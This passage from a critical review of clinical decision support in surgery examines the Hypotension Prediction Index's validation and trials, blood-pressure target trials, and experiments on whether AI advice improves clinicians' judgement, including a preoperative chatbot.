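A prescriber who dismisses the warning about nausea is usually right, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that such false alarms contribute to alert fatigue. Because of that fatigue, the other 29.3% of overridden opioid alerts need a closer look. Some of those patients may have had a mild rash years ago and tolerated the drug since, while others may have been in danger.

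### What a log has to record

To separate good overrides from bad ones, a log must first record exactly what the software displayed, when, and which readings it used. It must also show whether the message reached anyone in time, because an anaesthetist who opens a chat message twenty minutes later, when the patient is already in the recovery room, has not overridden it.

The order of alerts and treatments is hard to record accurately. Nanji and colleagues note that most anaesthesia record systems average vital signs over a minute or more, and that anaesthetists typically enter a drug after giving it. For example, if an anaesthetist sees the pressure falling and injects a vasopressor at 10:02, the alert sounds at 10:03, and the drug is recorded at 10:04, the anaesthetist will appear to have followed the alert even though it had no influence on the treatment. If the anaesthetist instead enters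 the correct time of 10:02, the alert will appear to have had no response. Scanning the syringe before the injection solves most of this problem, and infusion pumps can report their own changes.

The log should also record why the clinician overrode the recommendation, but the recorded reason may be inaccurate, because a hurried clinician may choose whatever is at the top of the menu. A reviewer needs to check a sample of reasons against the patient's condition at the time, preferably without knowing the outcome, because it is hard to call a decision reasonable after seeing that it ended badly.

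Outcomes are still useful, and for predictions an override is more informative than a treated alert. If the anaesthetist gives no treatment and the pressure stays up, the warning was false. If the pressure drops, the warning was right, although ignoring it may still have been reasonable given what the anaesthetist knew. A stable pressure after treatment doesn't show whether the warning was right unless the hospital withholds a random share of alerts, as in the triple low trial, and records what those patients' anaesthetists do without them. The same comparison shows how much of the adherence is due to the software.

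Nanji and colleagues would use such records to manage alerts. They would change or delete alerts with many appropriate overrides, retrain clinicians where many overrides are inappropriate, and keep the alerts that clinicians mostly accept. The first two steps make sense, but a high acceptance rate alone is not a good enough reason to keep an alert, because clinicians can also accept bad advice. They may accept nearly every alert because the software is excellent or because they have stopped checking it. Reviewers should therefore sample accepted alerts as well as overrides.

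## Whether following blood pressure predictions helps patients

Even when anaesthetists act on every alert, patients benefit only if the treatment improves their outcomes. The best evidence on this in anaesthesia comes from at least eight randomised trials comparing care guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) with ordinary care. Most found less hypotension with HPI-guided care, but together they have not shown fewer kidney injuries, complications or deaths.

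A warning that blood pressure will fall can help a patient only if it is correct, it comes early enough to be useful, and the anaesthetist acts on it. The treatment must then prevent or shorten a fall that would otherwise have injured the patient. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### From the pulse wave to a treatment

Each heartbeat sends a wave of pressure through the arteries, with a steep rise, a peak and a slower fall. The wave's shape depends on how hard the heart squeezes, how full the circulation is and how tight the blood vessels are. The HPI's developers described the wave with numbers called features. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) explains that the developers examined 3,022 single features and about 2.6 million combinations, and kept 23. The company has not disclosed which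 ones.

The HPI combines the features by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. In its general form, the calculation is

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₂₃*x*₂₃

Each *x* is a feature of the current wave, and each *b* is a constant that the developers fitted to past patients' data. The formula turns any value of *z* into a score between 0 and 100. A *z* of 0 gives a score of 50, and a *z* of about 1.7 gives a score of 85, the usual level at which the monitor sounds an alert. If the score stays there for 40 seconds, the monitor also displays a message suggesting treatment.

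The score doesn't indicate which treatment to give, so trials pair it with a protocol. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) used one that starts when the score passes 80. The anaesthetist then looks at other measurements on the same monitor to find the likely cause. If the amount of blood the heart pumps varies a lot with each breath from the ventilator, the circulation is probably underfilled, and the patient may need 250 ml of fluid. If the vessels are too relaxed, the anaesthetist gives a vasopressor, usually a small dose of ephedrine, or a continuous infusion of noradrenaline if the problem persists. A slow rise in the pressure wave suggests a weak heartbeat, so the anaesthetist gives an inotrope, a drug that makes the heart squeeze harder. The anaesthetist is meant to do all this while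 the blood pressure is still acceptable.

### How the development data inflated the accuracy

*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a review, reports that the HPI had a sensitivity and a specificity of 92% five minutes before a fall in pressure, and of 88% and 87% 15 minutes before. Wijeysundera and colleagues thought such high accuracy unlikely, since sudden bleeding or the surgeon's handling of an organ can lower the pressure with little warning. The developers had also excluded falls caused by interventions such as clamping an artery or moving the patient.

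Enevoldsen and Vistisen found a bigger problem in how the developers chose their examples. Examples of hypotension were samples of the wave taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the mean arterial pressure (MAP) fell below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Examples of no hypotension came from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg. Patients whose MAP stayed between 65 and 75 mmHg were therefore never used as examples of no hypotension.

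Suppose 100 patients have a MAP of 72, and 30 of them will soon drop below 65. In theatre, a warning for all 100 would be right 30% of the time. The development data leave out the other 70, because patients whose pressure didn't drop were included only if they were in the middle of a stretch above 75. In those data, the same warning would be right every time, and a program could get a perfect result for every pressure below 75 just by reading the current MAP from the monitor.

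This would explain the odd published result that one alarm level had almost no false alarms yet still caught more than 60% of falls in blood pressure. The selection may also have damaged the model. If a pressure below 75 always meant hypotension in the training data, the other features could not improve the model's predictions at those pressures, which is where an anaesthetist most needs help. *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024) argues that the HPI may have learned almost entirely from MAP.

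The developers had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that a false alarm matters little if the patient's pressure then settles between 65 and 75, and may even be useful because that patient is close to the limit. But treating such patients means giving drugs and fluid to people who might have been fine without them, and a hospital needs to know how many to expect.

Most later studies of the HPI's accuracy seem to share this selection problem. One that avoided it, by Ranucci and colleagues, found an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.95 in the original external test, but it included only 77 episodes of hypotension. Davies and colleagues compared the HPI directly with MAP and found the HPI clearly better (0.93 against 0.81). Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that this study has the same problem, because the HPI gave almost no false alarms, which is the pattern the problem produces. The published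 methods were not detailed enough to confirm this or rule it out.

### The index against a plain pressure alarm

An anaesthetist can already see MAP, so the HPI is useful only if it adds information. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) tested this with recordings from 91 patients in Amsterdam, who had 448 episodes of hypotension. The anaesthetists had not seen the HPI during surgery. The team compared HPI alerts with alarms that sound when MAP drops below a set level, and counted an alert as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

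| Alert | Average warning time | Positive predictive value | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| HPI at 85 or more, immediate | 2.4 minutes | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 70, immediate | 1.8 minutes | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| MAP below 72, immediate | 2.2 minutes | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75, immediate | 3.5 minutes | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| MAP below 72 for 40 seconds | Same as HPI for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

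The HPI's pop-up message was right about twice as often as a plain alarm set at a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 72 mmHg. Most of that advantage came from the message's 40-second wait, which filters out brief dips. With the same wait, the plain alarm was right half the time, gave as much warning as the HPI message and missed slightly fewer episodes of hypotension. A separate Dutch study of 100 patients, *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, also found that the HPI predicted hypotension no better than a MAP threshold.

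A score of 85 is also easy to misread as an 85% chance of hypotension. In Amsterdam, fewer than a third of the immediate alerts were correct.

The HPI does seem to pick up something in the pressure wave besides the pressure itself, because the same score occurred at a range of different pressures. The recordings did not include the drugs that patients received, so the researchers inferred treatment from sudden rises in pressure. If they missed some treatments, they will have counted some successful warnings as false, for both kinds of alert. The delayed MAP alarm was also theoretical, because current monitors don't offer it. An anaesthetist choosing among the alarms available today might reasonably prefer the HPI's pop-up, which gives fewer false alarms.

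The short warning is a greater concern. Clinicians typically take more than two minutes to adjust a vasopressor by hand after pressure has fallen, and the pop-up gives them about two and a half minutes' warning. An anaesthetist who responds at once may prevent the fall, but one who first finishes securing a breathing tube probably can't. The later treatment may still shorten the episode.

### Trials of HPI-guided care

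The trials mostly measure hypotension by a time-weighted average, which combines how low the pressure went with how long it stayed there:

time-weighted hypotension = average depth below 65 mmHg × minutes below 65 ÷ length of the operation in minutes

A patient who spends six minutes of a two-hour operation at a MAP of 55 scores 10 × 6 ÷ 120, or 0.5 mmHg.

*Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues, 2020), the trial that established the HPI's reputation, randomised 68 patients in Amsterdam and analysed 60. One group had the HPI and a treatment protocol, and the other had standard care. Median time-weighted hypotension was 0.10 mmHg with the HPI and 0.44 mmHg with standard care. The median time spent below 65 mmHg was 8.0 minutes with the HPI and 32.7 minutes with standard care.

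That is a very large effect. But one group had both the HPI and a protocol, and the other had neither, so the trial cannot show how much the prediction contributed. A plain alarm at 72 with the same protocol might have done as well. The anaesthetists also knew which patients were in the HPI group and that the trial was about low blood pressure. They may have watched those patients more closely or kept their pressure higher from the start.

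A pilot trial in Cleveland, published the same year, randomised 214 patients and found no benefit. Median time-weighted hypotension was 0.14 mmHg both with and without the HPI. Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts, which is the usual explanation for the result. A later Amsterdam trial's entry in the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen gives poor compliance as the most likely cause.

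Another possible explanation is that control patients, who received ordinary care, had about a third as much hypotension in Cleveland as in Amsterdam. An early warning can't remove much hypotension if anaesthetists are already preventing most of it. The HPI may therefore help most in hospitals where blood pressure control is poor, and a hospital could check its own records for this before buying it.

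Supporters of the compliance explanation point to a later analysis of the Cleveland data. When the team looked only at episodes in which clinicians intervened, the HPI group had less hypotension. Randomisation made the two groups of patients similar at the start, but it doesn't protect this comparison from bias, because the episodes that anaesthetists chose to treat probably differed between the groups.

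An extreme example shows how this could mislead. Suppose treatment has no effect, and the HPI passes 85 on 100 occasions in each group, 30 of which lead to hypotension. Anaesthetists who can see the alerts treat the patient on 50 of these occasions, chosen more or less at random, and 15 (30%) lead to hypotension. Those who can't see the alerts wait until the pressure is visibly falling. They treat the patient on 40 occasions, and 25 (63%) lead to hypotension. If we compare only the treated occasions, the HPI appears to have halved the risk, even though hypotension was equally common in both groups.

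The treatments do raise blood pressure, so the compliance explanation may still be partly right. The Cleveland analysis cannot separate the effect of treating early from the effect of which episodes were treated. A better test would randomise patients again in a setting where anaesthetists respond to more of the alerts. Anaesthetists did respond to more of the newer Smart Alerts, but that study had no control group.

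Two smaller trials had results similar to the Amsterdam trial's. Tsoumpa and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, studied 99 patients and found that median time-weighted hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the HPI and 0.50 mmHg without it. The HPI group also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, another vasopressor. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from keeping blood pressure higher across the whole group, which doesn't require predictions. Murabito and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, studied 40 patients and also found lower blood levels of substances that indicate organ damage. This may indicate organ protection, but a blood marker can improve without the patient benefiting, and 40 patients are too few to show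 a difference in organ failure.

*Acumen™ hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* followed 406 American patients, all monitored with the HPI. Their blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for an average of 9 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for other patients in older records. Because the study was not randomised, the difference could be due to different patients, different hospitals or general improvements in care over the years.

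Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the HPI, then sponsored a randomised trial, SMART-BP, that was meant to count complications within 30 days of surgery. The trial began at 11 American hospitals in November 2021, and the company ended it in December 2022 after enrolling about 400 patients. According to the registry entry, copied in trials.co's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, it ended because the study protocol was "not followed during data collection". That could mean that anaesthetists ignored the alerts, or that staff collected the wrong measurements. If anaesthetists did ignore the alerts, the company could not get them to follow the HPI consistently even in a trial designed for that purpose.

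### The trial in 28 hospitals

The best evidence on patients' outcomes comes from a trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues in 27 Spanish hospitals and one in Jordan. The manufacturer did not support the trial, and every hospital had to show that its staff already knew how to use the HPI. The trial included 917 patients having major abdominal surgery, most of them over 65. The main outcome was moderate or severe kidney injury within a week.

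Kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients with HPI-guided care and 7.0% with standard care (relative risk 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications of any kind affected 31.9% of the HPI group and 29.7% of the standard-care group, and there were five and four deaths, respectively. Both groups typically went home after six days.

These results are discouraging, but they don't rule out a useful benefit, because the confidence interval runs from a 46% reduction in kidney injury to a 49% increase. By the formula used earlier for the breathing score, detecting a reduction of a quarter, from 7.0% to 5.25%, would take about 2,900 patients per group, and this trial had about 460 per group.

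The trial also can't show why the HPI did not help patients, because the researchers did not record blood pressure during surgery or whether anaesthetists followed the protocol. Staff may have ignored many alerts. Or they may have followed them, but the standard-care patients, some of whom had other advanced monitors, were already well looked after. The HPI may also have reduced hypotension without this making any difference to the kidneys. Each explanation calls for a different response from a hospital. Blood pressure readings would have been the most useful of the missing data, and they were easy to collect because the monitors were already measuring blood pressure.

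The same researcher led a meta-analysis, *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025), which combined this trial with seven smaller ones, for a total of 1,534 patients. Patients with HPI-guided care spent about 20 fewer minutes with blood pressure below 65 mmHg. The odds ratio for kidney injury was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13), for complications 1.10 (0.83 to 1.46) and for death 0.96 (0.32 to 2.83). The team rated the blood pressure results at high risk of bias because anaesthetists always knew which patients had the HPI.

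These trials don't establish that preventing hypotension with the HPI fails to help patients, because the blood pressure and kidney results come mostly from different patients. The blood pressure results cover 617 patients in the seven small trials. The kidney results cover 1,310 patients, 917 of them in the large trial, which has no blood pressure data. At most 393 patients contributed to both, far too few to show whether those who avoided hypotension also avoided kidney injury.

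### Does higher pressure protect organs?

Trials of blood pressure targets test more directly whether keeping blood pressure higher helps patients, because they don't involve predictions. In HISTAP, which Cecconi and colleagues published in 2026, 18 Italian hospitals randomised 636 patients having major abdominal surgery. All were at least 60, took medication for high blood pressure and had at least one other risk factor. Anaesthetists kept mean arterial pressure at 80 mmHg or more in one group and at 65 mmHg or more in the other.

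According to Critical Care Reviews, 38.1% of the higher-target group died within 30 days or had major organ dysfunction within a week, compared with 48.9% of the lower-target group. Most of the difference was in kidney injury, which occurred in 23.5% of the higher-target group and 33.7% of the lower-target group. These kidney injury rates are much higher than in the 28-hospital trial, partly because HISTAP also counted mild injury.

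This is good evidence that, in patients like these, blood pressure during surgery can affect the kidneys. The benefit was limited to mild and moderate injury. Severe kidney injury affected 1.3% of both groups, and deaths were no less common with the higher target (eight, compared with six in the other group). More patients in the higher-target group needed a noradrenaline infusion (40.3% compared with 22.5%), and more received a blood transfusion (11.8% compared with 6.7%). Typical blood loss was the same in both groups, so the extra transfusions suggest that anaesthetists who knew the target also changed other parts of their care.

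HISTAP gives less support to the HPI than it may seem to. Patients in the lower-target group had an average MAP of 77 mmHg, so the trial in effect compared 88 with 77. The HPI warns of a fall below 65. A patient whose pressure stays at 77 would trigger few warnings, so an anaesthetist who followed the HPI would give care much like that in HISTAP's lower-target group. If HISTAP's result is correct, older patients with high blood pressure need treatment at pressures well above 65, and even accurate HPI warnings would not prompt it.

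Other large trials found no benefit from keeping blood pressure higher. PRETREAT, a Dutch trial described in the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025), used each patient's predicted risk of hypotension to set a target before surgery, which makes it the closest of these trials to the idea behind the HPI. Anaesthetists aimed for a MAP of at least 70, 80 or 90 mmHg in patients at low, intermediate and high risk, respectively. The researchers planned to enrol 5,000 patients but stopped at 3,247 because the trial had become very unlikely to show a benefit. Six months later, average disability scores were 17.7 with the targets and 18.2 with ordinary care (lower is better), and none of 23 other outcomes differed significantly.

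POISE-3, with almost 7,500 patients, found major vascular complications in 13.9% of those whose doctors tried to avoid low blood pressure and 14.0% of those whose doctors tried to avoid high blood pressure. IMPROVE-multi gave patients individual blood pressure targets, and 33.5% of them had a serious complication within a week, compared with 30.5% under routine care. BP-CARES used the same target as HISTAP, a mean arterial pressure of at least 80. Cardiovascular events were about as common with this target (14.5%) as with conventional care (13.6%).

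BP-CARES and HISTAP are both consistent with a higher blood pressure helping the kidneys but not the heart, since HISTAP didn't reduce cardiovascular events either (5.7% versus 5.4%). IMPROVE-multi is harder to reconcile with HISTAP. The difference may be that HISTAP chose patients with long-standing high blood pressure, whose kidneys may have adapted to it and may need more pressure to work properly. INPRESS, an earlier French trial in high-risk patients, also found less organ dysfunction with individual targets (38% versus 51%). The benefit may be real but limited to some patients, in which case a trial in a broader population would dilute it. HISTAP's result may also be partly due to chance, as positive results sometimes are when several trials test similar ideas.

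All these trials compare one acceptable pressure with another. None deliberately left patients at a MAP of 50 mmHg, so they are not a reason to ignore severe hypotension. In a 2025 statement, the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care recommends keeping MAP above 60 mmHg. It is uncertain whether a patient with a MAP of 70 mmHg benefits from being treated when software predicts a fall to 64 mmHg.

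An anaesthetist can reasonably treat an HPI alert as a prompt to look at the patient, but the evidence doesn't support requiring drug treatment after every alert.

### Showing a risk or recommending a treatment

The HPI trials gave anaesthetists both a prediction and a protocol, so they can't show whether the prediction alone would have been enough. Kappen and colleagues examined this question in two Dutch studies of nausea after surgery. The first, *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (2014), randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 11,000 patients. Half of the anaesthetists saw each patient's calculated risk of nausea on the screen, without advice about what to do.

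Seeing the risk led physicians to give about twice as many preventive drugs as their colleagues and to direct them more towards high-risk patients. Even so, nausea was about as common in both groups.

In the second study, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments* (2015), the software also recommended how many drugs to give. Researchers compared patients treated before and after this change, 1,483 in all. After the change, high-risk patients received an average of 0.5 more drugs, and the odds of nausea fell by 40% overall and by 55% for high-risk patients.

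It is plausible that software should recommend a treatment as well as show a risk, since a busy anaesthetist who sees "62%" still has to decide how to respond. The second study does not establish this, because it was not randomised and its benefit looks too large for the change in treatment. Each anti-sickness drug prevents roughly a quarter of cases, so an average of half an extra drug per patient should reduce a high-risk patient's chance of nausea from, say, 60% to about 52%. A 55% fall in the odds implies a drop to 40%. Something else probably improved at the same time, such as the choice of anaesthetic or the staff's attention to nausea.

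Large trials had already shown that the drugs prevent nausea, and nausea is itself what patients want to avoid, so patients should feel better if clinicians give the right drugs to the right people. Clinicians could follow recommendations to treat a predicted fall in blood pressure just as closely without helping patients, because it is still unclear which patients benefit from the treatment.

### Pooled results for decision support around surgery

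Wider evidence on decision support also shows larger effects on clinicians' actions than on patients' outcomes. The review by Cai and colleagues found that software roughly tripled the odds of following a guideline. It also pooled three studies of nausea after surgery, with 39,634 patients, and found that the odds of nausea or vomiting were 15% lower with the software (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.90). In the largest of the three, by Gabel and colleagues, 16.9% of patients had nausea or vomiting with a real-time checklist and 19.1% without it. That is about one fewer patient affected in every 45, a worthwhile benefit from a checklist that costs little to run.

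None of the three studies was randomised, so the narrow confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. The interval accounts for chance but not for other improvements in care over the same period.

The evidence on kidney injury is mixed. Nellis and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients having bowel surgery at a hospital where software identified those at high risk of kidney injury or readmission for extra care. Kidney injury fell from 11.3% to 8.8%. This is encouraging because the software guided care and the outcome mattered to patients, but the researchers compared past records. The study of the AlertWatch display, which had more than seven times as many patients, found no clear reduction in kidney injury.

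Only the AlertWatch, McCormick and TECTONICS studies counted deaths, and none found a significant reduction. Death after routine surgery is rare and has many causes, so a reminder or an alarm would have to be very effective to change the death rate.

The review's 12 randomised trials add less evidence than one would expect from that many, because only five enrolled patients. McCormick's trial had some 19,000 patients, and the other four had 622 in total. The remaining seven trials enrolled between 20 and 259 anaesthetists each and measured things such as test scores, checklist performance or opinions of the tool.

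## Whether clinicians judge better with AI advice

Experiments on judgement test whether clinicians who have seen the software's output come closer to the right answer than those who haven't. They don't test the other steps between a prediction and a patient's outcome. The largest randomised experiment of this kind in anaesthesia found no clear improvement, although the software had been accurate on past patients.

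### Predicting death and kidney injury

The experiment, Periop ORACLE, ran in the same St Louis control tower as TECTONICS. Staff there already read patients' records early in surgery and rated each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within a week, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. In *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, Fritz, King and colleagues (2022) planned to randomise these reviews so that in half of them the reviewer would also open a web page showing the predicted probability of each outcome and the facts about the patient that had contributed most to each prediction.

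The team had trained the models on most of a group of 84,455 patients from the same hospital and tested them on the rest. The AUC was 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury. In calculating the trial's sample size, the team assumed that clinicians who saw the predictions would become about as accurate as the models.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that clinicians did not judge better with AI advice. The results cover 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. The agreement figures are weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement.

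| | With predictions | Without predictions | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for death (AUC) | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Accuracy for kidney injury (AUC) | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |

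The trial does not rule out a useful effect. Its planners set 0.07 as the smallest worthwhile improvement in AUC, and both confidence intervals extend beyond that. Only 98 patients died, so the result for death is especially imprecise. For kidney injury, the best estimate is a small improvement.

Rohatgi and Mathur say that the models' predictions failed to help because clinicians anchored to their own. The agreement figures only partly support this. Clinicians who saw the models' predictions moved considerably closer to them, particularly on kidney injury, but gained little accuracy by doing so, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

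One likely reason is that the models and the clinicians tended to spot the same patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will die. A model flags 200 patients, including 16 of the 20, and a clinician flags 200, including 15. The model does slightly better, but 150 patients, including 14 who will die, are on both lists. The model's other 50 flags include only two patients who will die, so a clinician who adds all 50 to the list gets 25 extra warnings for each extra death predicted.

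There is some evidence of such overlap. The reviewers in Periop ORACLE agreed fairly well with the models' predictions even without seeing them, and *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk* describes high agreement between clinicians' own risk rankings and rankings made with a model's help. The control tower may have increased the overlap, because its staff worked from the same electronic record as the software and had not examined the patient.

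The five-step scale also discards information. A reviewer might put a patient with a 12% risk of kidney injury and one with a 25% risk in the same category, and the AUC then treats them as a tie. The models may also have performed worse on live patients than on old records. Clinicians agreed closely with the kidney model but reached only 0.73, which is hard to explain if the model still performed at the 0.90 it scored on old records. The trial's kidney analysis excluded patients who were already on dialysis or had very poor kidney function. If the earlier test included such patients, their outcomes may have been easy to predict.

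### Earlier experiments gave better results

Prescience, a system Lundberg and colleagues described in 2018, predicted low blood oxygen during surgery and showed which factors were raising or lowering the risk. They trained it on more than 50,000 operations and tested it by having a few anaesthetists review recordings with and without its help. The team estimated that if anaesthetists anticipate 15% of these episodes on their own, they could anticipate 30% with the system.

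The second was MySurgeryRisk, the preoperative risk tool built at the University of Florida. In a 2019 pilot by Brennan and colleagues, 20 physicians estimated the risk of six complications in 150 past cases, saw the software's estimates and could then revise their own. The AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 for the software and from 0.47 to 0.69 for the physicians' first estimates. After revision, the physicians improved significantly on two of the six complications, kidney injury and a long stay in intensive care, with a net 12% and 16% of patients, respectively, moved into a more suitable risk group. The physicians therefore made only partial use of the software's estimates, although these were much more accurate than their own.

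Both experiments probably made the software look more useful than it would be in practice, because clinicians have more to gain from a prediction when they lack their usual information. An anaesthetist watching a recording can't look at the patient's colour or listen to the chest, and a physician reading an old case can't ask about breathlessness on the stairs. Brennan's physicians also looked at every case twice, which might have improved their estimates even without the software. Periop ORACLE didn't have this problem because a separate group made its estimates without the predictions.

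The type of prediction may matter too. A model that uses minute-by-minute signals during an operation can draw on patterns that few people can follow by eye, while a model of 30-day mortality relies heavily on age, illness and type of surgery, which any anaesthetist considers. Palla, Hyland and colleagues studied an intermediate case, low blood pressure in the recovery room, in *Intraoperative prediction of post-anaesthesia care unit hypotension*. Their model combined information from before and during the operation and predicted better than clinicians working without it. The clinicians were willing to change their predictions when they saw its output.

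### What physicians want to see

MySurgeryRisk's developers later asked surgeons and anaesthetists what would make the tool useful. *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 sessions with 20 physicians, four of them anaesthetists. The physicians first talked through how they would assess a patient, then saw a prototype that showed nine risk scores, the patient's history and the outcomes of similar past patients.

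Much of what the physicians wanted to know was missing from the record. They wanted to know about frailty, recent weight loss, and above all what the patient could still do, such as climbing stairs or walking round the block. They also wanted to know how well an illness was controlled, since "diabetes" on a problem list is of little use without recent blood sugar results. Several distrusted the data the software would use. Medication lists were often out of date, and one physician complained that the hospital's record system was "filled with inconsistencies."

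The physicians trusted existing tools for reasons other than explanations. Most used a national surgical risk calculator, and one described reading the published studies, finding that they fitted, and concluding, "Okay, fine, I'll use this black box." Because they had to enter data into the calculator by hand, physicians tended to use it only for patients they already considered high-risk. A tool that fills in its own inputs could check every patient, including those nobody was worried about, in whom a missed risk is most likely.

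Timing was another difficulty, because some surgeons said they made an initial decision about operating while reading the chart, before the clinic visit. If the score arrives during the visit, they can use it only to check that decision.

### Adapting advice in complex sepsis

Most recommendations concern treatment rather than the narrow task of predicting a complication. The most informative recent experiment on treatment advice comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied software that advises on fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

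For each patient, the software finds 100 similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. This comparison can mislead if doctors gave the gentler treatments to patients who were less ill in ways the records don't show. The researchers first tested the software on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its advice seemed better than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in two kinds of complex case: patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and patients for whom very different treatments looked reasonable.

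The researchers then recruited 228 American critical care physicians and gave each four to six deliberately complex written cases. For each case, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment for the next four hours. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every option without seeing the software's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating. Each physician decided one case without help and the others with advice in one of three randomly assigned formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

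| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was poor advice in most of these cases, yet the physicians who received it made optimal decisions most often. They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. Their lead over physicians with no advice could be due to chance (P = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), so the experiment doesn't establish that the software improved decisions.

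Sivaraman and colleagues think bad advice did little damage because physicians adapted it. For example, if the software recommended a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid but also start a vasopressor. The researchers called such a plan "adjacent" because it was one step away from the recommendation. When the advice was good, physicians who saw it chose adjacent plans less often than unaided colleagues did (21.3% compared with 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose adjacent plans more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%), although this difference could be due to chance.

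Physicians were worse at deciding when to accept advice outright. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. Physicians therefore adapted bad advice in some cases and accepted it in others.

A few physicians' comments suggest how the adaptation works. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them were in the group that saw a single recommendation. One felt watched and judged. Physicians who saw several options were more likely to complain of confusion. Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid.

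The idea of adaptation is plausible but rests on only six cases. When the advice was poor, the odds that a decision was optimal were 48 times as high for plans adjacent to the recommended one as for plans further away, partly because of where the best treatments happened to lie in those cases. A small correction will usually be enough if the software is usually off by one step, but it leaves the physician close to a bad plan when the software's assessment of the patient is entirely wrong.

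Some of this should carry over to surgery. Anaesthetists use the same drugs and face the same choice between fluid and vasopressor, and an anaesthetist planning a high-risk operation the day before has time to reconsider. The experiment is much less like responding to an alarm in theatre. The physicians in the experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case to plan four hours of treatment, with nothing else to do. An anaesthetist has less time to think but can see within a minute or two whether a small dose of vasopressor was enough. The participants were also mostly academic lung specialists who had volunteered for a study about AI.

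Adaptation also makes most adherence figures less reliable. A typical log would record the physician who accepted the fluid and added a vasopressor as having either followed or overridden the advice, depending on the rule used to classify responses, and neither would be accurate.

### Language models in the preoperative clinic

Questions in a preoperative clinic suit a language model because they are written down, a guideline often covers them, and there is time to check the answer. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot they built for such questions at Singapore General Hospital. They condensed 35 local protocols, more than 400 pages, into about 36,000 words and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model.

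Five nurses and five junior doctors used PEACH for real patients, but only after making their own decisions. Of its 80 answers, 78 were accurate. In the 58 cases where a senior anaesthetist had given a view, its answer matched that view in 53.

PEACH wrongly advised stopping empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery, when the hospital's rule was three days. The protocol gave the rule for the drug's class but named only dapagliflozin as an example. After the team added empagliflozin by name, PEACH gave the right answer every time, and overall accuracy over three runs of the same questions rose from 96.7% to 97.9%.

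Ke and colleagues report that PEACH's accuracy of 97.9% is significantly above their benchmark of 95%. Their test treats three runs of 80 questions as 240 separate results and includes the questions that had exposed the fault. The accuracy is still impressive, but it does not show whether PEACH improves clinicians' judgement, because nobody used its answers. Two junior doctors rated the answers as likely to help them decide better or faster in 95% of cases, but they had not used them to make decisions.

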